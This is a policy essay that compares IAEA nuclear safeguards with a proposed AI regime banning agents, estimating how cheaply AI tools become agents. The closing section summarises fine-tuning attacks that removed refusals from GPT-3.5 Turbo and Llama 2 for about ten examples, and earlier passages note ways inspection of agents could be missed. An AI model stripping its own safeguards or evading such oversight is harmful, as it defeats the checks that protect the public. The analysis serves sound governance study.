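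Karnofsky's last instruction and the agentic loop are both in the surrounding software. If that software runs on a company's servers, inspectors could check whether the model's output goes to a screen or to a program that executes it. Inspecting code takes little effort, and the Knight Institute essay accepts it as a preliminary check, but it does not show how the user and the agent interact. It also fails if the user wrote the loop, because inspectors at the developer's offices would find an ordinary chatbot while the agent ran on somebody else's computer.

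Autonomy levels depend on both the software and how people use it. A certificate can record that an agent must ask for approval, but only records of use could show whether anyone considers the requests. Collecting those records would mean monitoring many customers rather than a few developers, a much bigger task than Aguirre's monitoring of large chip clusters.

### Agents already on the market

In March 2025, Aguirre could still describe general-purpose AI as a fairly loyal assistant that mostly took no actions of its own. He attributed this largely to its lack of competence, and noted that companies were already shifting their efforts towards agents.

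According to Reid and colleagues, by August 2026 organisations were using agents to process documents, answer customers and write production code. The companies that train the models give agents much of their skill, using reinforcement learning to improve multi-step planning and tool use. They also supply the software that runs the loop, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Agents do best in programming, where a computer can check the result quickly, and still struggle in fields such as law, where a qualified person has to judge it.

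A developer might cite this unevenness to argue that its product is not strongly autonomous, but the argument would probably fail under Aguirre's wording, since programming involves many-step tasks with real consequences. The leading products could then fall into tier 3, which requires approval before training, although their developers have already trained the models. To keep selling them, the developers would need the guarantee of bounded risk. Aguirre hopes mathematical proof will one day provide such guarantees, but says it currently works only for quite short programs and simple properties.

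So a tool-only regime would have to withdraw products that people already use as well as prevent new ones. Most parties to the NPT only had to promise not to acquire a weapon they had never had, which is easier. A company could comply by shutting down the agent software on its servers, but it would still have a model trained to plan and use tools, much as South Africa still had its highly enriched uranium and weapon builders after dismantling its bombs. Customers could keep the open-source alternatives they had already downloaded, such as OpenClaw.

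## Conversion times and timely detection in nuclear safeguards

The faster a government could turn a stock such as South Africa's highly enriched uranium into a bomb, the more often inspectors need to check it. The IAEA estimates this conversion time for each form of nuclear material and uses it to plan inspections. Its standard goals are to detect missing low-enriched reactor fuel within a year and missing highly enriched uranium metal within a month.

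### Quantities and conversion times

Inspectors look for losses large enough for a bomb. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) calls this amount a significant quantity, defined as roughly the amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. The planning figures are 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, which is enriched to below 20 per cent. These figures include an allowance for material that a state would lose in processing.

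Conversion time ends when the metal components are finished, and its length depends on the starting material. A state that starts with metal has only to shape it. If it starts with a compound such as plutonium oxide, it must make the metal first. Spent fuel needs reprocessing before that, and low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment.

The IAEA's estimates assume that all the necessary plants already exist and that the state has tested its processes, perhaps by making dummy components from a substitute material. They also assume that the state has built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. They exclude the time for transport to the plant and final assembly.

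Most governments would therefore take much longer. For low-enriched uranium, the IAEA assumes a conversion time of 3 to 12 months, far less than the 14-year average for centrifuge programmes. It uses the shorter time because a state might already have secretly built the plant it appears to lack.

### From conversion time to inspection schedule

Safeguards agreements under the NPT call for "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities", but the model text for those agreements defines neither phrase. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), by the American physicist Thomas Cochran, the IAEA adopted figures for both that its Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of outside experts, proposed in 1977.

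The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001), the edition before the current one, lists goals for how quickly inspectors should detect a loss of nuclear material. A state can make a bomb from "direct-use" material without enriching it or putting it through a reactor. The goal is one month for unirradiated direct-use material, three months for direct-use material still inside irradiated fuel, and one year for indirect-use material, which includes low-enriched uranium.

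| Starting material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal | Possible delay between finished components and detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | 1 month | About 3 weeks |
| Pure compounds of either, or fresh fuel containing plutonium | As above | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month | About 1 to 3 weeks |
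| Either material in irradiated fuel | As above | 1 to 3 months | 3 months | Up to 2 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year | Up to 9 months |

The last column is the detection goal minus the conversion time. The figure applies if a state takes the material just after an inspection and the inspector discovers the loss on the last day the goal allows.

Suppose two states each have 75 kg of uranium-235. The first has it in fresh reactor fuel enriched to 4 per cent, which contains 1,875 kg of uranium and counts as one significant quantity. The second has it in metal enriched to 90 per cent, which weighs only 83 kg but counts as three significant quantities.

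Inspectors check both stocks on 1 January, and both governments divert their uranium the next day. The second state could finish its first set of components between 9 and 12 January, but its inspectors are not due back until 1 February. Inspectors would have to visit every 7 to 10 days, or 36 to 52 times a year, to match the conversion time. The first state would need until at least the beginning of April, and perhaps until the end of the year, to finish its components, and its inspectors return the following January.

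The longest delay in the table is therefore for low-enriched uranium, the material furthest from a bomb. An annual check is early enough only if the state works at the slow end of the IAEA's range, and a state with a large hidden enrichment plant might work faster.

### What inspectors can notice

A well-timed inspection still fails if the inspector overlooks missing material. Whole fuel assemblies are fairly easy to count, and safeguards experts interviewed for *Nu Tools* (2021), a study of possible uses for neutrino detectors, generally considered existing methods good enough for counting them. However, the study also mentions documented cases in which states misused research reactors and IAEA safeguards failed to detect it.

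Reprocessing plants are much harder to inspect because plutonium moves through them as liquid and powder, and some of it sticks to the equipment. The operator takes the opening stock, adds what came in, subtracts what went out and compares the result with what is there. Inspectors call any difference "material unaccounted for". It may be due to theft or just measurement error.

*Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) considers a plant that processes 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year and measures its input to within 1 per cent. It calculates that accounting could not reliably detect a loss of less than 246 kg of plutonium, which is over 30 significant quantities.

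The calculation requires a 95 per cent chance of detecting a real loss and allows a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If measurement errors follow a normal distribution, the alarm threshold must be 1.645 standard errors above zero to keep false alarms to 5 per cent. A real loss must exceed that threshold by another 1.645 standard errors to trigger the alarm 95 per cent of the time. The smallest reliably detectable loss is therefore 3.29 standard errors. A plant of this size would handle a little under 7,500 kg of plutonium a year, and one standard error is about 1 per cent of that, or just under 75 kg.

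On the same assumptions, a loss of 8 kg would trigger the alarm about 6 per cent of the time, barely more often than no loss. Seals and cameras help, but Kuperman and colleagues point out that they cannot cover every pipe, valve and tank. More frequent stocktaking would also help, although a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week. Inspectors at such a plant could arrive on time every month and still miss enough plutonium for a bomb, so the one-month goal offers little assurance against small diversions.

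### Planning for a whole state

For many years the IAEA concentrated on the plants that states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, other governments learned how far Iraq had taken a secret weapons programme, and the agency began to consider each country's nuclear activities as a whole. According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), the first inspection plan tailored to a single state dates from 2001. By 2014 there were 53 such plans.

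For states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, planners now start with acquisition path analysis. They work out the technically plausible ways in which the state could obtain a significant quantity of bomb-ready material, without judging whether its government wants to. The IAEA gives the example of a state with a declared uranium conversion plant and a declared research reactor. One path has four steps:

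1. The state diverts uranium from the conversion plant.
2. It makes the uranium into targets at a secret site.
3. It irradiates the targets in the research reactor to make plutonium.
4. It extracts the plutonium at another undeclared facility.

Planners set an objective for detecting each step, then choose inspections and other measures to meet it. Inspectors who miss the diverted uranium may still detect misuse of the reactor.

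The IAEA has also changed its definition of detection time. In 2001 the term meant the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its discovery. In the 2022 edition it means the time available to detect a step on the path, such as the time from the diversion to the end of the path. The new definition makes it easier to see that a longer path gives inspectors more time.

But the new approach can also lead to fewer inspections. According to slides from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), routine inspections of light-water reactors, the most common kind of power reactor, can fall from four a year to one under the Additional Protocol. One inspection a year is too few for the three-month goal for irradiated fuel, which four would fit. The IAEA allows the longer interval once it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, since spent fuel is of little use for a bomb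 without a reprocessing plant.

Kuperman and colleagues doubt that the IAEA can be so sure. To be sure, it would have to be able to find every secret plant in the country and know that nobody could send the material abroad for processing. Outsiders also have less information to judge by. The Washington think tank FDD (2017) complains that the agency still sets goals for quantity and timeliness in its guidelines, but no longer shows in its annual safeguards report whether inspectors met them.

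### Cochran's criticism

Cochran accepts the IAEA's estimate of 7 to 10 days for metal and checks it against the Hiroshima bomb. He estimates that the Oak Ridge plant had probably not produced enough uranium for that bomb before 14 July 1945. The metal took about two days to reach the Los Alamos laboratory, and the last finished components left by air on 26 July. Los Alamos must therefore have made these components in nine days or less, with the non-nuclear parts already built and tested.

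He finds it "puzzling" that the detection goal for this material is as long as a month. He adds that inspections are in practice less frequent than even the goals require, because the IAEA lacks resources and member states resist.

Matching the detection goal to the conversion time would not satisfy Cochran either, because nobody could apply effective diplomatic pressure in ten days. He doubts there would even be time for IAEA staff to report to the agency's Board of Governors and for the Board to report to the UN Security Council.

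Cochran also argues that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too large. Lowering them would make inspection harder, because inspectors would have to detect much smaller losses and a state might need less time to process the material. If he is right, 8 kg of plutonium does not fit the IAEA's definition, since nobody could rule out a bomb made from much less. The allowance for processing losses could hardly explain a factor of eight.

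Cochran concludes that non-nuclear-weapon states should not have enrichment plants, reprocessing plants of pilot scale or larger, or a significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Japan would have to give up its plutonium stock and its reprocessing, and the Netherlands would have to give up its commercial enrichment plants. Both would presumably object, citing Article IV of the NPT.

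His criticism of the one-month goal is hard to rebut on its own terms. Twenty years later, the Nuclear Policy 101 slides still list the same conversion times and goals side by side and describe timely detection of metal diversion as impossible.

### Guidelines and deterrence

The IAEA never adopted the figures as guarantees. Cochran acknowledges that the advisory group called them provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not requirements. This explains how a one-month detection goal could coexist with a ten-day conversion time, but the goal still allows more time for detection than conversion takes.

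A better defence is that safeguards are also meant to deter. Their two objectives under the model agreement are the timely detection of diversion and "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection". A government may decide against building a bomb because it expects to be caught and punished, even if nobody could stop it in time.

Surprise also matters for deterrence. If inspectors come on a fixed day each month, a government that diverts metal the next morning can count on ten days without an inspection. If visits come randomly and independently, averaging one a month, the chance of at least one within those ten days is about 28 per cent. By 2014 the IAEA had arrangements for unannounced inspections at 50 facilities in 23 states.

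A 28 per cent chance of being caught might worry a government that depends on foreign trade and allies, but it might not worry one that has already accepted sanctions or expects a war. The IAEA says the level of deterrence is essentially impossible to quantify. Deterrence is a good reason to keep inspecting, but it does not assure other governments that they could still prevent a bomb after the inspectors find something.

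### Detection plus response

That assurance requires a stricter test than the IAEA's goals. If other governments rely on inspection to stop a bomb, permission is safe only if

D + R < C

where D is the time from the diversion to its detection, R is the time they need for an effective response, and C is the conversion time. If inspectors are likely to miss the diversion altogether, as with small losses at a large reprocessing plant, D has no reliable upper limit and the test fails.

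For highly enriched metal, the detection time D can be 30 days under the IAEA's goal, while the conversion time C is at most ten, so the test fails even before counting the response time R. For low-enriched uranium, D and C can both be a year, which leaves no time for R even if the state is slow. In 2001 the IAEA said that detection time should roughly correspond to conversion time, which allows inspectors to use the whole conversion period and leaves other governments no time to respond.

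R is usually long as well. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains that the IAEA normally responds to a significant anomaly by first asking the state for clarification. It may then ask for more information, repeat its measurements or request a special inspection. According to *Assessing the Risk of Proliferation via Fissile Material Breeding* (2024), a long international review follows, and collective action comes only after that. The three months' notice that a state must give before leaving the NPT is too short to help, because a prepared state could turn separated plutonium or highly enriched metal into components several times over in that time.

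The real C is somewhat longer than the IAEA's figure, since a state still has to move the material and assemble the bomb. It is much longer for a state that hasn't built the necessary plants, provided that inspectors or foreign intelligence services would notice the construction. Acquisition path analysis can help most with such a state, because other governments may have years to respond if they discover a secret enrichment plant before it opens, but days at best if they learn that metal has disappeared.

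Governments can also increase C by restricting the forms of material that a state may hold. Cochran's proposal would do this, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group's limits on enrichment and reprocessing exports already do. A country with only power reactors and imported fuel can pass the test comfortably, because it would first have to build a plant that others might detect. Japan has tonnes of separated plutonium and fails the test on the IAEA's figures, so other governments cannot count on inspection to give them time to stop it from making a bomb. The same test applies to a tool-only regime, with C as the time needed to turn an AI tool into an agent.

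## What it takes to turn an AI tool into an agent

For an AI tool, C can be an afternoon or several months, depending on what the developer has already trained the model to do. The easiest way to convert a tool is to put a scaffold around the model without changing its weights. If that isn't enough, a programmer can fine-tune the model on a few examples of agents at work, or train it with large-scale reinforcement learning. Building a scaffold requires only access to the model, which an ordinary paid account may provide. Training requires the weights, or a company that sells fine-tuning as a service. The estimates below assume a model that does not refuse the work, because removing refusals is a separate job.

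### Adding a scaffold

In their basic chat form, even leading models still work turn by turn, as Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, point out. The model answers and the user decides what happens next. A scaffold puts a program in the user's place. Arunkumar and colleagues write one pass through the loop as five operations:

1. O<sub>t</sub> = Φ(S<sub>t</sub>). The software turns part of the state of the environment, S, into an observation, O, such as an error message.
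2. M<sub>t</sub> = μ(M<sub>t−1</sub>, O<sub>t</sub>, Z<sub>t−1</sub>, E<sub>t−1</sub>). It updates the memory, M, with the observation, the previous plan, Z, and the feedback from the previous action, E.
3. Z<sub>t</sub> ~ P<sub>θ</sub>(Z<sub>t</sub> | M<sub>t</sub>, O<sub>t</sub>). The model writes a new plan.
4. A<sub>t</sub> ~ π<sub>θ</sub>(A<sub>t</sub> | Z<sub>t</sub>, M<sub>t</sub>). The model chooses an action, A.
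5. S<sub>t+1</sub> = Env(S<sub>t</sub>, A<sub>t</sub>). The software carries out the action, which changes the environment and produces new feedback.

The symbol θ stands for the model's weights, which stay the same on every pass. Anything the agent learns during a task goes into M, which for a language model is mostly text that the software feeds back in. A programmer who can store text and run commands can therefore build the whole loop without training anything, but the resulting agent may not be competent. Reid and colleagues call the harness and scaffold "necessary but not sufficient", because the planning still has to come from the model.

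*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) reported an early experiment on how much the loop adds. It tested OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problems from 12 Python software packages. A problem counts as solved if the package's tests pass after the fix. The model solved 1.31 per cent of the problems when ordinary software picked out the relevant files and the model had one chance to write a fix. With the SWE-agent scaffold, the same model solved 12.47 per cent.

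Just over half of the gain came from the loop. On a subset of 300 problems, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.67 per cent in one attempt, 11 per cent in a loop with an ordinary command line, and 18 per cent with SWE-agent. The improvement from 11 to 18 per cent came from commands designed for a language model, including a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time and an editor that rejects changes with syntax errors. Some features that seemed sensible lowered the score. With a search tool that showed results one by one, as human programmers' software often does, the model solved only 12 per cent, compared with 15.7 per cent with no special search tool, apparently because it looked through every match.

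Yang and colleagues report an average cost of $1.59 in model use for each problem solved. That average excludes failures, which were seven-eighths of the total. They capped spending at $4 a problem, so if every failure had reached the cap, the total cost per success would have been about $30. These figures cover only running the agent. Converting the tool into an agent took design work by seven researchers, who published the code so nobody has to repeat that work.

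Yang and colleagues also tried the scaffold with Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, but found their performance as agents "subpar". One reason was that Llama 3 could take in only about 8,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads or writes) at a time, while GPT-4 Turbo could take in 128,000.

Scaffolds have since become much simpler. *mini-swe-agent* describes a newer version from the same project whose agent is about 100 lines of Python, with roughly another 100 for set-up, and reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solves 74 per cent of SWE-bench Verified with it. SWE-bench uses this program to compare models because it supplies only a command line and a simple loop.

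Most of the improvement from 12 per cent in 2024 to 74 per cent must have come from the models, because the scaffold shrank over the same period by a factor that its makers put at 100. The two scores are not strictly comparable. The 74 per cent is from SWE-bench Verified, a smaller, hand-checked selection of the problems, and an OpenAI audit in February 2026 found that leading models had seen some of them in training.

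### What a better memory adds

A scaffold can still make a large difference to a strong model if it handles memory well. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so an agent has to work out the goal as well as the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for the same model, published on the same day in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes. It scored 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

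Those are the best scores in each harness, and they come from different settings for how long the model reasons. At matching settings the comparison looks like this:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost of the test | Provider Adapter harness | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |

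Astra scored 35 points higher at low effort with a good memory than at maximum effort in the Standard harness, and it cost less. An inspector who tested it only at low effort in the Standard harness would have recorded 17.5 per cent and might have concluded that it was a poor agent.

The jump from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent measures how much an agent gains from remembering its own reasoning. Both harnesses run the loop, so Astra is an agent in both, and the jump does not show the distance from tool to agent.

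Astra's developer had also trained it to use that kind of memory. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and cut the model's output to a sixth. OpenAI explains that it trains its models to work with retained reasoning, so the programmer only had to enable two settings to give the model the conditions it had been trained for.

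Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* makes a bigger claim, reporting that this open-source harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.16 to 99.95 per cent. The makers were testing their own product, and the two scores may not come from the same games, so the claim needs an independent check.

Strong models can write part of the scaffold too. When ARC Prize gave Astra an isolated computer to run code on, Astra built a set of programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a route finder, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. In 2024, a programmer would have had to write most of that code.

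### Fine-tuning on a few examples

If a model performs badly in the loop, the next thing to try is fine-tuning it on demonstrations of agents at work. In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on only 78 examples, and they argue that autonomy comes from carefully chosen demonstrations rather than from large amounts of data.

Each example was the complete record of a task, including the request, the model's reasoning, its commands and the results. Sixty of the requests came from practising developers and researchers. Xiao and colleagues chose the other 18 from several thousand that OpenAI's GPT-5 had generated from real changes to software. Four PhD students worked through all 78 with GPT-5 acting as the agent, and repeated each task until it succeeded. The records averaged 42,400 tokens, or about 3.3 million in total.

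They used these records to fine-tune GLM-4.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Its score on AgencyBench, a test of ten long tasks, rose from 45.1 to 73.5 per cent. Fine-tuning the same model on 10,000 examples from another collection raised it only to 47.8 per cent, and fine-tuning on a collection of 260 examples lowered it to 29.2 per cent.

The 78 examples improved GLM-4.5, which was already an agent. According to *GLM-4.5* (2025), its developers trained it on 23 trillion tokens, including many synthetic records of agents at work. They then fine-tuned it on millions of examples, some of them agent tasks, and applied reinforcement learning. The resulting model solved 64.2 per cent of SWE-bench Verified and ranked second on agent tests among the models they compared. The 78 examples contained about one seven-millionth as many tokens as the original training.

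The improvement was also narrower than it first appears. Xiao and colleagues report that GLM-4.5's average on a wider group of tests rose from 43.0 to 57.2 per cent, but that average includes AgencyBench. Without AgencyBench, the simple average of the seven other measures in the same table rose from 42.1 to 45.6 per cent. When the models had no access to the command-line tools, the score rose from 48.7 to 50.0 per cent.

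Part of the AgencyBench gain might come from practice on similar questions. Xiao and colleagues illustrate their requests with a web version of the board game Gomoku, and building one is also among the ten test tasks. Perhaps they took the illustration from the test, but if it was one of the 78 training requests, one-tenth of the test was compromised.

The computing for a job like this is affordable. Full fine-tuning usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a model with 355 billion weights needs 5.7 terabytes, which requires about 70 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Renting those chips for a day at $2 to $3 per chip-hour costs roughly $3,000 to $5,000. The students' time probably cost more, and the method needs a stronger agent to imitate.

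A second small experiment is better documented, but it concerns reasoning rather than action. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,000 questions and had a Google model write out its reasoning and answer for each. They selected 1,000 for difficulty, variety and quality, and used them to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 7 chip-hours, which at the same rental prices would cost at most about $20.

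On the 30 problems of a difficult 2024 mathematics competition, the model went from 8 correct answers to 15. It reached 17 when software made it reason for longer. Whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, the software suppressed its stop signal and added the word "Wait", which often led it to check its work. The choice of training examples also mattered a lot. Without the added reasoning, a version trained on 1,000 examples picked at random solved only 11 problems, compared with 15 for the version trained on the selected ones.

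Here too, the starting model had already been trained extensively. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes pretraining on 18 trillion tokens, fine-tuning on more than a million examples, and two stages of reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning examples included mathematics worked out step by step. So s1 shows that $20 of training can greatly improve the reasoning of a model that already reasons, but not that it can turn a chatbot into an agent.

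### Large-scale reinforcement learning

The developers of GLM-4.5 and its rivals gave their models much of this ability with reinforcement learning. Training an agent this way takes more preparation than training a model to answer questions. The developer must collect many tasks whose results a computer can check, such as fixing bugs that come with tests. The model attempts each task many times, and each attempt needs its own simulated computer so that the model can run commands safely.

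*GLM-5* (2026) describes a fairly typical training sequence for one of Zhipu AI's later models. Pretraining began with 27 trillion tokens. A middle stage then used long records of agents at work to extend the text the model could handle from 4,000 to 200,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning followed in three rounds, for reasoning, agent tasks and general use. A company could skip much of this training if 78 examples were enough to make an agent from scratch.

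The Chinese company DeepSeek has published unusually clear costs for one such stage. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo et al., 2025) puts the cost of turning the company's base model into a reasoning model at $294,000, for 147,000 chip-hours priced at $2 each. The two main training runs used 512 chips for about 198 and 80 hours, or less than 12 days in all. The final training run for the base model, DeepSeek-V3, cost $5.576 million according to DeepSeek's technical report, so the reasoning stage cost about 5 per cent as much.

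Both figures leave out salaries and most of the earlier research. R1 also learned mainly to solve mathematics and programming problems that a computer could mark. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it could not use tools such as search engines, and that they had done relatively little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate. Training an agent has the same difficulty, since the computer must carry out every action and wait for the result. So $294,000 is better taken as a minimum for this kind of conversion.

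At the leading edge, the stage has become far more expensive. When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had used Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 chips, to run reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining. This included training the model to use tools such as a code interpreter and a web browser. xAI did not disclose the cost, but if this stage needs about as much compute as pretraining, it roughly doubles the bill, whereas DeepSeek's added 5 per cent. DeepSeek showed how little it took to get good reasoning from a strong base model, while xAI was trying to beat every other model on the market.

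### Whether training creates the ability or elicits it

These costs would matter less if every strong model already had the ability to act and training only brought it out, because a cheap method might then replace an expensive one at any time. Muennighoff and colleagues lean towards this view for reasoning, suggesting that pretraining had exposed their model to a great deal of reasoning and that the 1,000 examples merely activated the ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) goes further and treats the same result as revealing that the ability is "latent in pretrained weights".

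One detail of the s1 experiment supports them. By Muennighoff and colleagues' own grading, only 53.6 per cent of the 1,000 worked answers were correct. The model can hardly have learned much new mathematics from answers that were wrong nearly half the time. It more likely learned to work at length and check itself. But "pretrained" is too narrow, because the starting model had also been through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and some of what s1 brought out may have come from those stages.

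Venhoff and colleagues avoided that problem in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) by working with base models. They identified kinds of reasoning step, such as checking an earlier result, in models trained to reason. For each kind, they found an adjustment to the base model's internal signals that made it take such a step. A trained reasoning model determined when to apply each adjustment. The base model closed up to 91 per cent of the gap between its performance and the reasoning model's on mathematics tests. Its weights were unchanged, and the adjustments were made at only 12 per cent of its tokens.

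That is good evidence that base models can carry out the individual steps. However, the 91 per cent figure is the best case, and the base model relied on a fully trained model to choose which step to take and when, which is a large part of what an agent does.

More training also keeps helping after the first easy gains. Muennighoff and colleagues compare s1, which was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, with a model of the same size that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000. The DeepSeek model solved 72.6 per cent of the competition problems, and s1 solved 56.7 per cent. Nobody had yet shown that training on 1,000 examples could match the DeepSeek model's score.

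The evidence for latent ability is weaker for action than for mathematics. LIMI cannot settle the question, because GLM-4.5 was already an agent before the experiment began. The SWE-agent results suggest that some models had little latent ability to act in 2024, since a scaffold that worked well with GPT-4 Turbo did not work well with Llama 3, though this was partly because of Llama 3's short context window.

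The difference between creating an ability and eliciting it is probably one of degree. Suppose a model recovers from a failed command once in every fifty attempts. The ability is in some sense already in the weights, but an agent that needs it several times an hour will make no progress. Reinforcement learning can make the rare recovery the usual response, and this may be what makes the agent work even if it adds no new kind of step.

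Improvements made after pretraining are a problem for regulators who rely on compute limits. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson and colleagues (2023) estimated how much pretraining compute it would have taken to match the gains from scaffolds, better prompts and fine-tuning. Most of the techniques they surveyed were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase, although the gains applied to particular tasks. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. With a fivefold gain, a model trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP could perform some tasks as well as one trained at Aguirre's cap of 10<sup>27</sup>.

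### A conversion table for AI

The IAEA's conversion times assume that a state has already built its plants and tested its methods. An equivalent table for AI needs equally generous assumptions, so the estimates here assume that the people doing the conversion have skilled engineers, rented chips, published training software and a model that does not refuse requests. They want an agent that can finish about half of the programming tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Costs include wages but not the expense of running the finished agent.

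The table gives the report's own estimates, which are rough:

| Starting system | Steps that remain | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model already trained to use tools over many steps | Write or download a loop; connect it to a command line and a memory | Up to $1,000 | Minutes to a day |
| The same model, to be improved for one kind of work | Collect 50 to 1,000 worked examples; fine-tune; add the loop | $1,000 to $50,000 | 1 to 6 weeks |
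| Strong base or chat model with no training as an agent | Build tasks with automatic checks; fine-tune on examples; reinforcement learning; add the loop | $300,000 to $10 million | 1 to 6 months |
| Narrow scientific model, for use by an existing agent | Write a connection through which the agent can run the model | Up to $1,000 | Hours to days |
| Narrow scientific model that must itself become a general agent | Train a new language model; then train it as an agent; add the loop | $6 million to hundreds of millions | 6 months to 2 years |

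The estimate for a model already trained to act is the most reliable, because anyone can check it by downloading and running the 100-line program. For fine-tuning, preparing the examples takes most of the time. If each of LIMI's 78 tasks took one student a full day, the four students would have needed about four weeks.

The weakest estimate is for the strong model with no training as an agent. Its lower end is what DeepSeek paid for reasoning training, and its upper end is a guess at the extra cost of simulated computers, failed experiments and staff. The range for building a new language model goes from the cost of DeepSeek's final training run to the hundreds of millions that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for a leading system. In practice, nobody would build a new model while they could download a suitable one.

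Adding a loop takes less time than any conversion in the IAEA's table, where the shortest time is 7 to 10 days, for finished plutonium metal. Training a model to act takes closer to the 3 to 12 months that the IAEA estimates for low-enriched uranium. A tool-only regime would therefore face very different problems depending on whether the models it left in circulation needed only a loop or also needed training.

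### Generality and reliability

A narrow scientific model such as AlphaFold is far from being an agent. It predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. It can't read a request or write a command, even with more computing power, so an agent loop would have very little to use.

A programmer could still build a search program around AlphaFold that alters a protein sequence, predicts the new shape, keeps the change if the shape is closer to a target, and repeats. That system pursues a goal and adjusts to results, so it is an agent of a kind, but it can only design proteins. To get anything more general, the programmer would give AlphaFold to a language-model agent as one of its tools. The general ability would then come entirely from the language model, so a ban on converting AlphaFold would target the wrong system.

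How close a tool is to being an agent depends on what it can take in and produce, as well as how many subjects it covers. A model that only writes computer code is much narrower than a chatbot, but it may be just as close to an agent, because a computer can run its output and return the result as text. A model trained to answer history questions in prose has more to learn before its output is useful as a command. Regulators who want to keep tools far from agents would need to consider both breadth and the kinds of input and output a model can handle.

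The work needed to turn a tool into an agent depends just as much on how reliable the agent must be. Reid and colleagues distinguish capability (success under given conditions) from reliability (consistent success over repeated trials). If a task has n steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p<sup>n</sup>. For Aguirre's 20-step task, an even chance of success requires a p of about 96.6 per cent, or 34 errors per thousand steps, while success nine times in ten requires 99.5 per cent, or 5 errors per thousand. For a 100-step task, success nine times in ten requires 99.9 per cent, or 1 error per thousand.

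Real agents can do better than this formula predicts because they can correct mistakes they notice. A programming agent gets an error message within seconds. Reid and colleagues point out that long-range planning has no such check, and early mistakes affect every later step. An agent for such work may need much more training than one that fixes software, even if both start from the same model.

Some users can manage without the training. If an agent succeeds half the time and its attempts are independent, five attempts give a 97 per cent chance of at least one success. That is good enough for someone who can recognise a success and doesn't mind the failures, such as a hobbyist who wants a working program or a criminal trying to break into a computer. A bank that wants an agent to make payments can't rely on repeated attempts, because each failure might send money to the wrong person. Starting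 from the same chatbot, the hobbyist and the criminal could have a usable agent today, while the bank might still be months away from one.

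## Removing restrictions from released models

The criminal who could have a usable agent today still needs a model that will do as he asks. Developers usually fine-tune chat models to refuse harmful requests, and under a tool-only regime they might also train them to refuse to act as agents. The conversion table is for a model without such restrictions. Removing them usually takes little work if the weights are public, but the amount depends on how the developer imposed them.

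A model trained to refuse a request still has the ability to carry it out. With unlearning, the developer goes further and adjusts the finished model so that it does badly on one subject, such as the biology of dangerous viruses, but keeps its other abilities. A developer can also leave the material out of the training data so that the model never gains the ability.

Removing refusals only requires changing the model's behavior. Reversing unlearning requires restoring access to knowledge that experiments show is mostly still in the weights. If the knowledge is absent, someone has to teach it to the model, using material that contains it. Researchers often measure this work in fine-tuning steps. In each step, the training program processes a small batch of examples and adjusts the weights once.

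### Refusals

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues overcame the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples for less than $0.20, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). The attack also worked on Meta's open-weight Llama 2. Other groups, including Lermen and colleagues, also published fine-tuning attacks in 2023.

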